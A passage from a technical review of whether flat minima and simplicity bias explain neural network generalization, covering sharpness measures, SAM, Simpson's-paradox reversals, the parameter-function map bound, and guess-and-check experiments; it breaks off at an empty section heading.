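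With squared error, every training example contributes its full squared gradient to the trace. With logistic loss, each squared gradient is multiplied by e^(−|f|)/(1 + e^(−|f|))², where f is the network's output. This factor falls from 0.25 at f = 0 to about 0.000045 at f = 10, which is why the memorizing networks that Qiao and Wang constructed can be arbitrarily flat. They note that for similar networks with a single input and squared error, any solution that fits noisy labels exactly must be sharp.

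Qiao and Wang also prove a partial positive result. Call a training example uncertain if the network's output on it lies between −γ and γ, for a chosen threshold γ. Between the leftmost and rightmost uncertain examples, flatness limits the total change in the function's slope, though only weakly near the edges. The function then cannot bend sharply back and forth to fit noise. This limit does not apply to a fully memorizing network, because it has no uncertain examples.

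To rule out such networks, Qiao and Wang assume that the test loss approaches the best possible value as n grows, however slowly. The learned function must then be uncertain in roughly the same places as the true one. Within that region, if the network also fits the training data at least as well as the true function does, flatness speeds up the convergence, and the excess test loss falls at about n^(−2/5), close to the best possible rate. With 32 times as much data, the bound falls to about a quarter.

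Flatness improves the rate here, but another condition has to ensure that the network learns at all. One sufficient condition is that the network fits the training data well and the norm of its weights grows more slowly than n. Qiao and Wang do not prove that gradient descent finds such solutions, but in their experiments, larger step sizes led to smoother functions.

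## Do flatter trained networks generalize better or use simpler features?

Theory gives no general answer to whether flat solutions are simple. In experiments, researchers train many networks, measure each one's sharpness, and check whether the flatter ones have lower test error or a smaller generalization gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy). Flatter networks tended to generalize better in early experiments, but mostly not in later ones, which used larger networks and more varied comparisons.

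Keskar and co-authors drew attention to the question in 2017 by observing that larger batches tended to increase both sharpness and test error, as *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. This doesn't show that sharpness caused the errors. Small batches lower the limit on how sharp a stable minimum can be, but they might improve predictions for some other reason.

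In 2019, Jiang and co-authors ranked some 40 measures by how well they correlated with generalization. They used networks trained with many different settings to classify CIFAR10 images or SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Measures based on sharpness had the highest correlation. Dziugaite and co-authors criticized this kind of ranking in 2020, as Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) report in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. An average over many networks can hide failures. For example, a measure that ranks networks correctly when the batch size varies but backwards when the depth varies may still do well on average. Dziugaite and co-authors wanted a measure to predict generalization under each kind of change.

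### Sharpness follows the learning rate

Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the test on larger models, using adaptive sharpness because rescaling the layers does not change it. In most of their image experiments, they allowed each weight to change by up to 0.2% of its size and searched for the combination of changes that raised the training loss most.

With cross-entropy, even adaptive sharpness depends on how confident a network's predictions are. Take a linear classifier with one weight w and one training example whose input and label are both 1. To second order, its adaptive sharpness is w² times the second derivative of the logistic loss. This is 0.166 at w = 5 and 0.0045 at w = 10, so doubling the weight makes the solution 37 times flatter without changing any predicted class. To remove this effect, Andriushchenko and colleagues also measured sharpness after dividing each example's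 class scores by their standard deviation.

They measured the rank correlation between sharpness and test error, which is the share of pairs of networks that the two quantities order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. If flatter networks predict better, the correlation should be clearly positive.

| Networks | What varied | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
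| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training length, weight decay, augmentation | Not predictive on ImageNet, negative on three altered versions of it |
| 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
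| ResNet18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR10 | Learning rate, SAM, augmentation, mixing of images | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure |
| Small vision transformers trained on CIFAR10 | The same | Down to −0.68 |

The BERT result is the most relevant to whether flatter networks use simpler features. The 50 copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences but very differently on HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on shallow cues such as shared words. On one part of HANS, the accuracy of such copies ranged from 5% to 55%. Sharpness on the training data barely predicted which copies relied on the shallow cue.

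Higher learning rates gave flatter solutions, as the stability limits predict, but a high rate doesn't always improve predictions. It often helps when a ResNet is trained from random weights. When CLIP is fine-tuned, however, a high rate overwrites features that the model learned from a much larger data set and that are more robust to unusual images. The flatter fine-tuned models therefore did worse on sketches and other altered images.

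Andriushchenko and colleagues also doubt that a single measure of sharpness could work for all data. They analyse two invariant measures in networks like the earlier two-product example, where each input's coefficient is a product of two weights. One measure equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and the other equals the largest absolute value, though these formulas are exact only for data that a single set of coefficients fits. The sum ranks the coefficients (3, 0) as flatter than (2, 2), and the maximum does the opposite. The sum suits problems in which most inputs are irrelevant, while the maximum suits problems in which all inputs matter about equally. The researchers then trained 200 such networks on a problem with 90% irrelevant inputs. The measure based on the sum had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, and the two measures could rank the networks in opposite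 orders.

### Regularized networks at sharper minima

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained ResNet, VGG and vision transformer models on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet with weight decay, data augmentation (random crops and flips), SAM or combinations of these. They compared each network with a baseline that had the same initial weights and order of training data, so the two differed only in which of these methods were used. They repeated every comparison with ten seeds.

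They measured sharpness mainly with two quantities that rescaling whole layers does not change, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness. Despite its name, a high relative flatness means a sharp solution. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, the averages were as follows (adding the test accuracy and the generalization gap gives the training accuracy):

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on corrupted images | Relative flatness |
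|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 0.186 | 58.6% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.174 | 58.6% | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.108 | 66.3% | 75 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 0.077 | 68.8% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 0.014 | 71.4% | 4,971 |

Calibration error is the gap between how confident a network is and how often it is right. The Fisher–Rao norm ranks the five kinds of training in the same order. Two networks trained with different seeds also disagreed less often when both were regularized. They gave different answers on 28% of test images at baseline and on 7% with augmentation and SAM.

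The baseline was thus the flattest and the least accurate, though weight decay alone significantly improved only calibration. In one exception, a VGG network on TinyImageNet, SAM raised test accuracy from 60.4% to 63.8% without significantly increasing sharpness. The common plots of loss along two directions in parameter space were misleading here, since they often showed wider valleys for regularized networks that were sharper by the invariant measures.

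### How a correlation can reverse

Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated the ResNet18 experiment with other batch sizes and learning rates. Their results show how two researchers could reach opposite conclusions from the same networks:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Baseline: relative flatness | Baseline: test accuracy | Augmented: relative flatness | Augmented: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
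| 256 | 0.001 | 34.6 | 72.0% | 2,903 | 88.6% |
| 128 | 0.001 | 27.9 | 76.7% | 3,735 | 90.5% |
| 256 | 0.01 | 16.6 | 83.8% | 1,605 | 92.1% |
| 128 | 0.01 | 8.8 | 85.0% | 2,865 | 92.3% |

Among the baseline networks, flatter ones are more accurate. But in every row, augmentation makes the network both much sharper and more accurate, so sharper networks appear to predict better when all the networks are pooled. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Similarly, in the ResNets that Andriushchenko and colleagues studied, sharpness correlated strongly with test error among networks with the same augmentation and image mixing, but not across all of them.

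Neither trend establishes a cause. In the baseline column, a higher learning rate or a smaller batch may have produced both the flatness and the accuracy, and across each row, augmentation may have produced both the sharpness and the accuracy.

### The tight-boundary experiment

Mason-Williams and colleagues propose that sharpness reflects the complexity of the learned function. By complexity they mean things like the structure of the decision boundary and the precision it requires. They tested this by training a three-layer network with 100 seeds on 100 points arranged in two concentric circles, one per class.

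They first randomized some of the labels. The networks needed up to 20,000 passes over the data to fit them, instead of the usual 300. Their decision boundaries became irregular, and both invariant measures of sharpness rose. This agreed with earlier work that linked sharp minima to memorization.

They then restored the correct labels and enlarged the inner circle in steps until its radius was 90% of the outer circle's. Every network classified all training and test points correctly. Sharpness still rose as the gap between the circles narrowed, though the relative flatness measure stayed orders of magnitude below its values for random labels. A network at a sharp minimum has therefore not necessarily memorized its training data.

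### Does sharpness measure the complexity of a function?

In the circles experiment, the margin changes, but the ideal boundary is a circle at every step, and a circle of radius 0.95 takes about as many bits to describe as one of radius 0.5. The experiment therefore doesn't show that sharper networks compute more complex functions, in the sense of functions that need longer programs. With a narrower margin, a network also needs larger weights to become equally confident, and all these networks had the same 300 training passes to grow their weights.

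The image experiments have a similar weakness because the networks did not fit their training data equally well. Augmentation lowered ResNet18's training accuracy only to 99.0%, but it lowered the vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR10 from 100% to about 74%, and the transformer's relative flatness rose from 347 to 38,466. A network that fits less well is less confident, and in the one-weight example lower confidence alone raised sharpness.

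SAM's radius ρ, the length of its uphill step, affected ResNet18 in the same way. Raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.25 reduced the share of training images the network fitted from 100% to 93% and increased its relative flatness from 75 to 4,876. At the smallest radius, 0.0025, the network fitted nearly all the training images and was flatter and slightly more accurate than the baseline. Confidence may also explain why weight decay raised sharpness and improved calibration but left accuracy unchanged, since smaller weights give less confident outputs. Measuring sharpness with normalized outputs, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did, would help separate these effects.

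Another experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues counts against their interpretation. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR10 with completely random labels until it fitted all of them, then measured sharpness using the original labels. The Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.03 to 283, but this is hard to interpret because the network was confidently wrong about most of the original labels and so was not at a minimum of that loss. Relative flatness is more informative because they computed it for the last layer, where the curvature of cross-entropy depends on the predicted probabilities but not on the labels. It rose only from 34 to 47.

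The network with augmentation had a relative flatness of 2,973 on the same unaltered images. If relative flatness measured complexity, this network's function would be about 63 times as complex as one that reproduces 50,000 random labels. The difference is better explained by confidence, since the random-label network was very confident and the augmented one was less so.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also fitted networks to standard test functions of two variables and found sharper solutions for the more intricate ones. But the functions differ greatly in scale. On the study's inputs, the sphere function x² + y² has a maximum of 24.5 and the Rosenbrock function about 25,000. In the toy network, multiplying the target by ten multiplies the lowest possible trace by ten without making the function more complicated.

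They acknowledge that function complexity still needs a formal definition and that the causal links remain unresolved. But their matched comparisons refute the claim that a network that predicts better must be flatter by these measures.

### Measuring the function directly

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measure simplicity from a network's outputs instead of its weights. They gradually blend one input into another and fit a polynomial to the changing outputs. To score each path, they multiply the absolute value of each coefficient by the degree of its term and add the results. The "effective degree" is the average score over many pairs of inputs. If the output along a path is twice the first-degree term, the path scores 2, and adding a fifth-degree term with coefficient 1 raises the score to 7. Effective degree is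 close to smoothness in the input, one of the seven senses of simplicity, and rescaling the layers cannot change it.

In ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR10 with 27 combinations of settings and three seeds for each, effective degree correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than sharpness, adaptive sharpness or the norm of the weights did. In versions of CLIP fine-tuned with blended images, effective degree rose as the gap grew, while both kinds of sharpness fell. The reported correlations may be somewhat inflated because they use the best-performing variant of each measure.

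They also followed a network that grokked division modulo 97. Effective degree rose during memorization, peaked around the time the network began to predict new examples well, and then fell. Sharpness either fell early or fluctuated, so it gave a less clear signal.

Penalizing effective degree also raised a small vision transformer's test accuracy on CIFAR10 to 90.8%, compared with 87.8% for ordinary training and 87.9% for SAM. But the authors point out that the penalty can fail when the easiest features to exploit don't hold up on new data.

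### SAM and features that are hard to learn

SAM gives a more direct test of whether seeking flatness makes features simpler. Andriushchenko and co-authors reported in another 2023 paper that SAM leads to low-rank features. Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, found that image classifiers trained with SAM also had a smaller ℓ1 norm than those trained with SGD. These results suggest simpler features, but SAM also makes networks rely less on whichever feature is easiest to learn, which makes them less simple in that sense.

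Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, used four data sets in which two features both help to predict the label. In Waterbirds, for instance, pictures of water birds mostly have water in the background and pictures of land birds mostly have land. After training, they fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to the network's last-layer features. It had to predict one of the two features on balanced data, where the other gave no help. A low probe error means that the network represents the feature well. They called the feature with the lower probe error under SGD the easy one:

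| Data set | Hard feature | Easy-feature error, SGD → SAM | Hard-feature error, SGD → SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | Gender | 10.9% → 8.7% | 20.9% → 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 11.7% → 7.8% | 21.8% → 19.7% |
| CIFAR-MNIST (objects paired with digits) | Object | 0.1% → 0.1% | 12.7% → 10.2% |
| FMNIST-MNIST (clothing paired with digits) | Clothing | 5.8% → 0.3% | 11.6% → 10.5% |

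Networks trained with SAM represented the hard feature better in all four cases, but for Waterbirds and FMNIST-MNIST the difference was no larger than about one standard deviation of the method whose results varied more. On those two datasets, SAM improved the representation of the easy feature more than that of the hard one. The table is therefore stronger evidence that SAM improves the representation of hard features than that it balances easy and hard features.

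To explain the effect, Springer and colleagues built a network that processes an easy feature (a linear pattern) and a hard feature (a spiral) separately, then adds their contributions. They used a version of SAM whose uphill step changes only the last-layer weights. This step reduces the easy feature's weight by a larger proportion than the hard feature's, which affects the next update in two ways.

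One consequence is that the uphill step changes how much each example counts. Suppose the easy and hard features contribute 4 and −1 to the score of one example and 0 and 3 to the score of another. Both scores are 3, so SGD gives both examples a weight of 1/(1 + e³), or 0.047. If the uphill step halves the easy feature's last-layer weight, the scores become 1 and 3. The first example, which the hard feature gets wrong, now has a weight of 0.27, nearly six times that of the second. The other consequence is that a larger share of each update goes to improving the hard feature, because the last-layer weights also determine how much the update changes each feature.

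In the toy network, either effect alone improved the hard feature, and together they accounted for all of the gain. On CelebA and Waterbirds, Springer and colleagues confirmed that SAM weights the examples more evenly, but they could not check the second effect directly because ordinary networks do not represent each feature separately. Neither effect involves the curvature of the loss, so SAM's benefit may come from the path it takes during training rather than from the flatness of the solution it reaches.

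### Evenness or delay?

Nguyen and colleagues prove a related result for a two-layer network with the activation z³. A fast-learnable feature of strength βₑ appears in a share α of the examples, and a weaker, slow-learnable feature of strength β_d appears in all of them. Early in training, a neuron's alignment w with a feature grows at a rate proportional to αβₑ³w² for the fast feature and β_d³w² for the slow one. With α = 0.9, βₑ = 1 and β_d = 0.2, the fast feature grows about 110 times as quickly when the two alignments are equal. SAM's uphill step first reduces each alignment in proportion to its growth rate, so SAM holds back the fast feature more.

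They prove that SAM still learns the fast feature first, but that early in training the difference between the two alignments is always smaller than under gradient descent. In their simulation, this was not only because SAM learns more slowly. SAM picked up the fast feature after about 450 steps, compared with about 250 for gradient descent, but from about step 500 it was ahead on the slow feature while still behind on the fast one. They also prove that the slow feature makes up a larger share of a SAM step than of an ordinary gradient step.

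If uneven learning is the problem, changing the data should also help. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network briefly, grouped the examples of each class by the network's outputs, duplicated the group with the higher loss, and restarted training. This improved test accuracy on CIFAR10 and four other image data sets for both SGD and SAM. On a balanced test set for Waterbirds, SAM improved performance by 6.2% and the duplication method by 5.8%. The duplication method is not designed to find flat minima, but it also lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the SGD solution on CIFAR10, though not as much as SAM did. Flatness could therefore be a by-product of learning features more evenly. SAM lowered this eigenvalue but raised the invariant sharpness measures of Mason-Williams and colleagues, which is another reason to ask which kind of sharpness a result refers to.

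A low-rank representation can still capture hard features well. A network that represents only the type of bird and the background needs two independent directions, while one that represents the type of bird and many irrelevant details needs more. SAM can therefore strengthen the preference for low rank while weakening the preference for easy features.

### Language models

Language models do not meet several conditions of the theory. Their loss stays well above zero during pretraining, and their checkpoints are often not minima. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this also affects measurements of flatness, since away from a minimum the largest rise in loss within a small radius mostly reflects the size of the gradient, not the curvature.

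The drift towards flatter solutions requires gradient noise whose covariance is proportional to the Hessian, which label noise provides under squared error. Language models may come closer to meeting this condition than it seems, because text is also noisy, in that the same beginning can continue in different ways. If a model's predicted probabilities matched the true ones exactly, the covariance of the gradients would equal the Hessian, by a standard identity for cross-entropy. Training could then conceivably drift along the set of such models, but real models only approximate the true probabilities. The drift also takes on the order of 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0003, that is about 11 million steps before any constant factors.

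There is some evidence that flatness helps language models. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu et al., 2023), cited by Mason-Williams et al., associates flatter solutions with features that transfer better to new tasks. If models with the same pretraining loss differ in this way, the loss alone does not determine what they have learned. Springer et al. cite a 2021 paper by Bahri et al. in which SAM improved transfer learning in language models. This is evidence that SAM helps, but not necessarily that it helps because of flatness.

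The BERT experiment found no such link, and a small experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues had mixed results. They trained a four-layer version of GPT-2 to tell which country a name came from, using 15,000 generated names. SAM raised relative flatness from 14 to 188 and improved calibration, but not test accuracy (87.6% without SAM and 87.4% with it). Augmentation raised relative flatness to 218 and accuracy to 88.8%. The results are weak evidence about pretraining on text, because the task was classification and the baseline model fitted it completely.

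Engineers often adapt large models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank addition to them. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* notes that researchers have barely discussed how sharpness relates to generalization in this setting. Researchers have also begun to use SAM in the later stages of training. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies it to learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and reports that it reduces "distribution sharpening", a different kind of sharpness in which a model concentrates its probability on a few kinds of answer. The paper also says it is difficult to identify how flatness-aware reinforcement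 learning changes a language model's behaviour.

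## Do simple functions occupy more of parameter space?

Sharpness describes the loss near one parameter setting, but many settings can compute the same function. If simple functions take up more of parameter space than complex ones, training may be more likely to reach them, whatever the curvature at the point where it stops. The description-length argument depends on real architectures giving larger regions to functions with short programs, but it doesn't show that they do.

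### Curvature, local volume and total volume

Discussions of "wide" minima often run together quantities that can differ enormously:

- Curvature: how fast the loss rises around one parameter setting.
- Local volume: the size of the low-loss region near one setting.
- Total volume: the share of parameter space, under a stated prior, whose settings compute a given function, wherever they lie.

In the toy network f(x) = abx, suppose the prior draws a and b independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function but have curvatures of 4 and 200.02. Suppose also that any setting with ab between 0.9 and 1.1 counts as computing roughly this function. The prior has about a 0.7% chance of drawing such a setting within a distance of 0.5 of (1, 1), but less than a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of drawing one within the same distance of (10,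 0.1), because it almost never draws a weight as large as 10. The total volume, which is the probability of drawing any such setting, is 2.7% for both because they compute the same function.

Rescaling therefore changes curvature and local volume but not total volume, if the prior stays fixed. Changing the prior does change total volume. When the prior's standard deviation is 1, slopes near 1 are about 12 times as probable as slopes near 3, but when it is 2, they are only 2.5 times as probable.

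In larger networks, total volume also includes many separate copies of a solution. Reordering the 1,000 units of a hidden layer gives about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ parameter settings that compute the same function, and a local measurement covers only one of them.

### The parameter–function map and its bound

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the map from a network's parameters to the function the network computes. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with parameters drawn from the prior computes f. For a classifier on a finite set of inputs, f is the list of predicted labels. Many parameter settings give the same list, and P(f) is the total volume of those settings under the prior.

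They apply a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for a wide range of maps from inputs to outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. If a = 1 and b = 0, a function of complexity 20 has a probability of at most one in a million, and a function of complexity 100 has a probability of at most about 1 in 10³⁰.

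A coding argument explains why such a bound should hold:

1. A short program can run the network on every parameter setting (stored to finite precision) and add up the prior probability of each function.
2. Knowing these probabilities, it can give each function a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits, so that common functions get short codewords.
3. The program together with the codeword outputs f, so the Kolmogorov complexity of f is at most −log₂ P(f) plus the length of the program.

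A function with a large total volume must therefore have a short program. The earlier argument about flat minima had the same form, but it based the code length on a single region of weights, whereas this one counts every weight setting that computes f.

The bound requires a nonlinear map that is much simpler than its typical outputs and that gives the same function for many parameter settings. The map also must not produce mostly pseudorandom outputs, which have short programs but look complex by any practical measure. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet these conditions. For a network with n yes-or-no inputs, the description of the map grows only as the logarithm of n, while a typical function takes 2ⁿ bits to write out.

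### What random networks compute

To test the bound, Valle Pérez and colleagues randomly sampled the parameters of a ReLU network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. It has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. Some functions came up repeatedly, whereas if all were equally likely, even ten billion random draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7r), so the most common one occupies about 1.1% of parameter space. If this rule held for all the functions, their probabilities would span about 39 orders of magnitude.

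They measured complexity with a Lempel–Ziv score, which counts the distinct phrases a compression algorithm uses to encode the 128 outputs. Every high-probability function had a low score. More probable functions also tended to have smaller minimal Boolean expressions. The same relationship between probability and complexity appeared in a convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR10 images. For that network, they had to estimate the probabilities from a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that a random network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide.

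A bias towards simple functions has to be very strong to matter, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If P(f) falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If P(f) falls more slowly, the network is more likely to compute a complex function, because there are so many more of them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this by weakening the bias in ten-layer tanh networks on the same seven-input problem. They did so by raising the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8. Large weights put such networks in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

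When the weights had a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Yet when Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs of a simple target, the networks that started from these larger weights predicted the other 64 much less accurately than those that started from the smaller weights. Training usually found functions simpler than the target when it started from the smaller weights, and more complex ones when it started from the larger weights. Both kinds of network did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that picks uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data does no better than chance on any target.

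Starting from larger weights also changes the path of training, so this comparison alone does not isolate the effect of volume. But Mingard and colleagues then multiplied each network's prior over complexity by an estimate of how well functions of that complexity fit the data. The product predicted the main trends in the complexity of the trained networks without using information about the optimizer.

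### A simple function can still be rare

The bound is only an upper limit, so it rules out functions that are complex and common but allows functions that are simple and rare. For example, a ReLU network without biases outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0, so it can never compute the function that always outputs 1, even though that function has one of the shortest programs possible. A network without hidden layers cannot compute whether the number of ones among its inputs is odd, though a one-line program can.

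Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not prove that a map is biased, only that any bias must stay within the bound. They also cite a result that random draws usually land close to the bound. That result describes the functions that a network typically produces, so it does not guarantee that a particular simple function will be close to the bound if the architecture represents it badly. One can infer that a function with a large total volume is simple, but not that the simplest function that fits the data has the largest total volume.

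The theorem is also weak at the scale of the experiments. Writing out a Boolean function with 128 possible inputs takes only 128 bits, and a program that describes the network and adds up its probabilities is probably longer than that. The evidence for the seven-input network is therefore the measured relationship, not the theorem. The Lempel–Ziv score has limits too. It depends on the order in which one lists the possible inputs, which is not a property of the function, and it gives low scores to nearly constant functions.

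Nearly constant functions are prominent in the evidence. In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) trained a similar seven-input network many times and recorded the 1,000 functions it found most often. Most of these gave the same answer on nearly every input. Such functions are simple, but the result is weaker evidence about functions that a short program can produce and whose outputs vary a lot.

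### Total volume as a predictor of test error

Among those 1,000 functions, the ones with larger total volumes also had flatter minima. To see whether volume or flatness better predicts test error, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to sort images into two classes, using 500 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR10 pictures of cars and cats. They added varying numbers of wrongly labelled examples to the training set. The networks still classified the original training examples perfectly, but they did worse on test images as the number of wrong labels they also had to fit increased.

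The logarithm of P(f) correlated closely with test accuracy, while sharpness (here the largest rise in loss within a small box) had a much more scattered relationship with it. Replacing SGD with Adam, or with a variant of SGD designed to find flat regions, broke the correlation between sharpness and accuracy in several cases but left the correlation between log P(f) and accuracy almost unchanged.

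They also tracked sharpness during a single training run. The network fitted its training data at epoch 140. After that, its predictions and P(f) stayed constant, but sharpness kept falling as the network became more confident. At epoch 639 they multiplied the weights of one layer by 5.9 and divided those of the next by 5.9, which made sharpness jump without changing P(f). Further training briefly disturbed the function and quickly brought sharpness back down, so SGD did not stay at the sharp solution.

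Learning theory gives a reason to expect this correlation. If f fits all m training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 500 examples and δ = 0.05, a function with P(f) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ has an error of at most 0.14. For P(f) = 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, the bound is 0.56, which is too high to be useful. Unlike the bounds based on a region of weights, this bound does not depend on which weights training found.

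For the image tasks, Zhang and colleagues estimated P(f) from a Gaussian process rather than by counting parameter settings. The wrong labels they used also produced large differences in test error between networks that had learned and networks that had partly memorized. Total volume may explain these large differences but not the smaller ones between optimizers or settings, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a separate question.

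### Does training sample functions by volume?

Even if simple functions have large total volumes, which solutions gradient descent finds might depend on something other than volume. The volume hypothesis is that it depends mostly on volume, and that most of the parameter space that fits the training data predicts well. Almost any method of fitting the data would then work. Pakman and colleagues regard this as a consequence of simplicity bias, not an independent explanation, because whether a solution predicts well depends on the test data as well as the network.

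In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared two probabilities for each function that fits the training data. One is the chance that SGD finds the function from a random start. The other is the chance of getting the function by drawing random parameters and keeping only those that fit the data, which is P(f) divided by the total volume of all functions that fit. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counted how often each set of test predictions appeared.

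The two probabilities agreed closely on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar signals, and for SGD, Adam and several other optimizers. The probabilities of functions that fit the data can vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, so a modest bias from the optimizer is small by comparison. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks predict well mainly because of their architecture, and that the optimizer makes smaller differences.

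But the volumes again came from Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks. The squared-error experiments also compared only functions that both methods had found. Valle Pérez and colleagues had found that SGD produced weights with about a tenth of the variance assumed in their prior. Using the measured variance made their error bounds much worse, above 50% however many of the training labels they had corrupted. These results led them to suggest that SGD may be more likely to find flat regions than their volumes alone would predict.

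### Guess and check

A more direct test, "guess and check", replaces gradient descent with drawing random weights until a network fits the training data. It therefore samples solutions exactly in proportion to the volume of parameter space they occupy. The method is extremely slow, so experiments have had to use very small training sets. For 10,000 MNIST images in two classes, the error bound of Valle Pérez and colleagues implies that roughly 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰ random networks fits every label.

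Chiang and co-authors reported in 2022 that guess and check predicted about as well as gradient descent, and better in wider networks. Peleg and Hein disputed this in 2024, as *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier result to flaws in the comparison, including how Chiang and co-authors initialized the networks and normalized the loss. In their own tests, with up to 32 training examples, guess and check did worse than gradient descent. Width improved gradient descent but not guess and check. Depth made both worse, but they hedged this result because it conflicts with much other evidence.

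For matrix factorization with activations such as tanh or none at all, Alexander and colleagues prove that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it is no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. This happens because the entries of a product of very wide random matrices become independent Gaussian numbers. In the earlier completion problem with rows (1, 1) and (1, x), fitting the three known entries would then give no information about x. Gradient descent from small weights still recovers the matrix in at least some of these cases.

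Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random square matrices, rescaled to a fixed norm, is close to rank one, and a rank-one matrix that fits the three known entries must have x = 1. Alexander and colleagues prove that, for linear networks and a rank-one target, the probability of a poor solution falls at least as fast as one over the depth if the measurements detect every low-rank matrix about equally well. This supports the conjecture of Huh and colleagues that low-rank solutions take up a larger share of parameter space in deeper networks. In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, guess and check did better with more depth and worse with more width, as the theorems predict.

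The result on width need not carry over to images. In matrix factorization, each column of the matrix is the network's output on a separate input, and these inputs are perpendicular. A wide random tanh network gives independent outputs on perpendicular inputs. Similar images are far from perpendicular, so even an infinitely wide network gives correlated outputs on them, and fitting one image gives information about the network's output on another. The theorems on width and depth also use different priors, and the width theorem keeps the permitted training loss fixed as the network grows.

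### From 30 to 600 examples

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the conflicting results came from different amounts of data. Yang and co-authors had estimated volumes for larger training sets and found that typical low-loss networks often predicted at least as well as those trained with carefully tuned SGD. To study training sets of intermediate size, Pakman and colleagues used small networks whose weights are all 1 or −1. They estimated how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations it has already visited often. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally, the number of weight settings for each can be estimated from how strongly the walk had to avoid it. Some runs took more than 600 hours.

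They compared the test accuracy at which the volume of perfectly fitting networks peaks, where a random solution would almost certainly land, with that of full-batch gradient descent. The first three columns of results below are for the smallest network on MNIST. The last covers three networks on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST:

| Training examples | Random solution | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Range of gaps |
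|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 21.2 to 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 8.3 to 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 5.4 to 13.5 |

The gap was smaller at 600 examples than at 30 in all six cases, though for one network on MNIST it fell to 8.3 points at 300 examples and then rose to 12.6. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data is scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data increases.

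This trend depends on how one measures the advantage. For the network in the table, the random solution's error rate is 1.7 times that of gradient descent at 30 examples and 2.2 times at 600, so gradient descent's relative lead grew. With the same network on Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent still led by at least 5 points at 600 examples, so these results do not show that the lead disappears with enough data. Networks with continuous weights may also behave differently.

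### Measuring the region around a trained network

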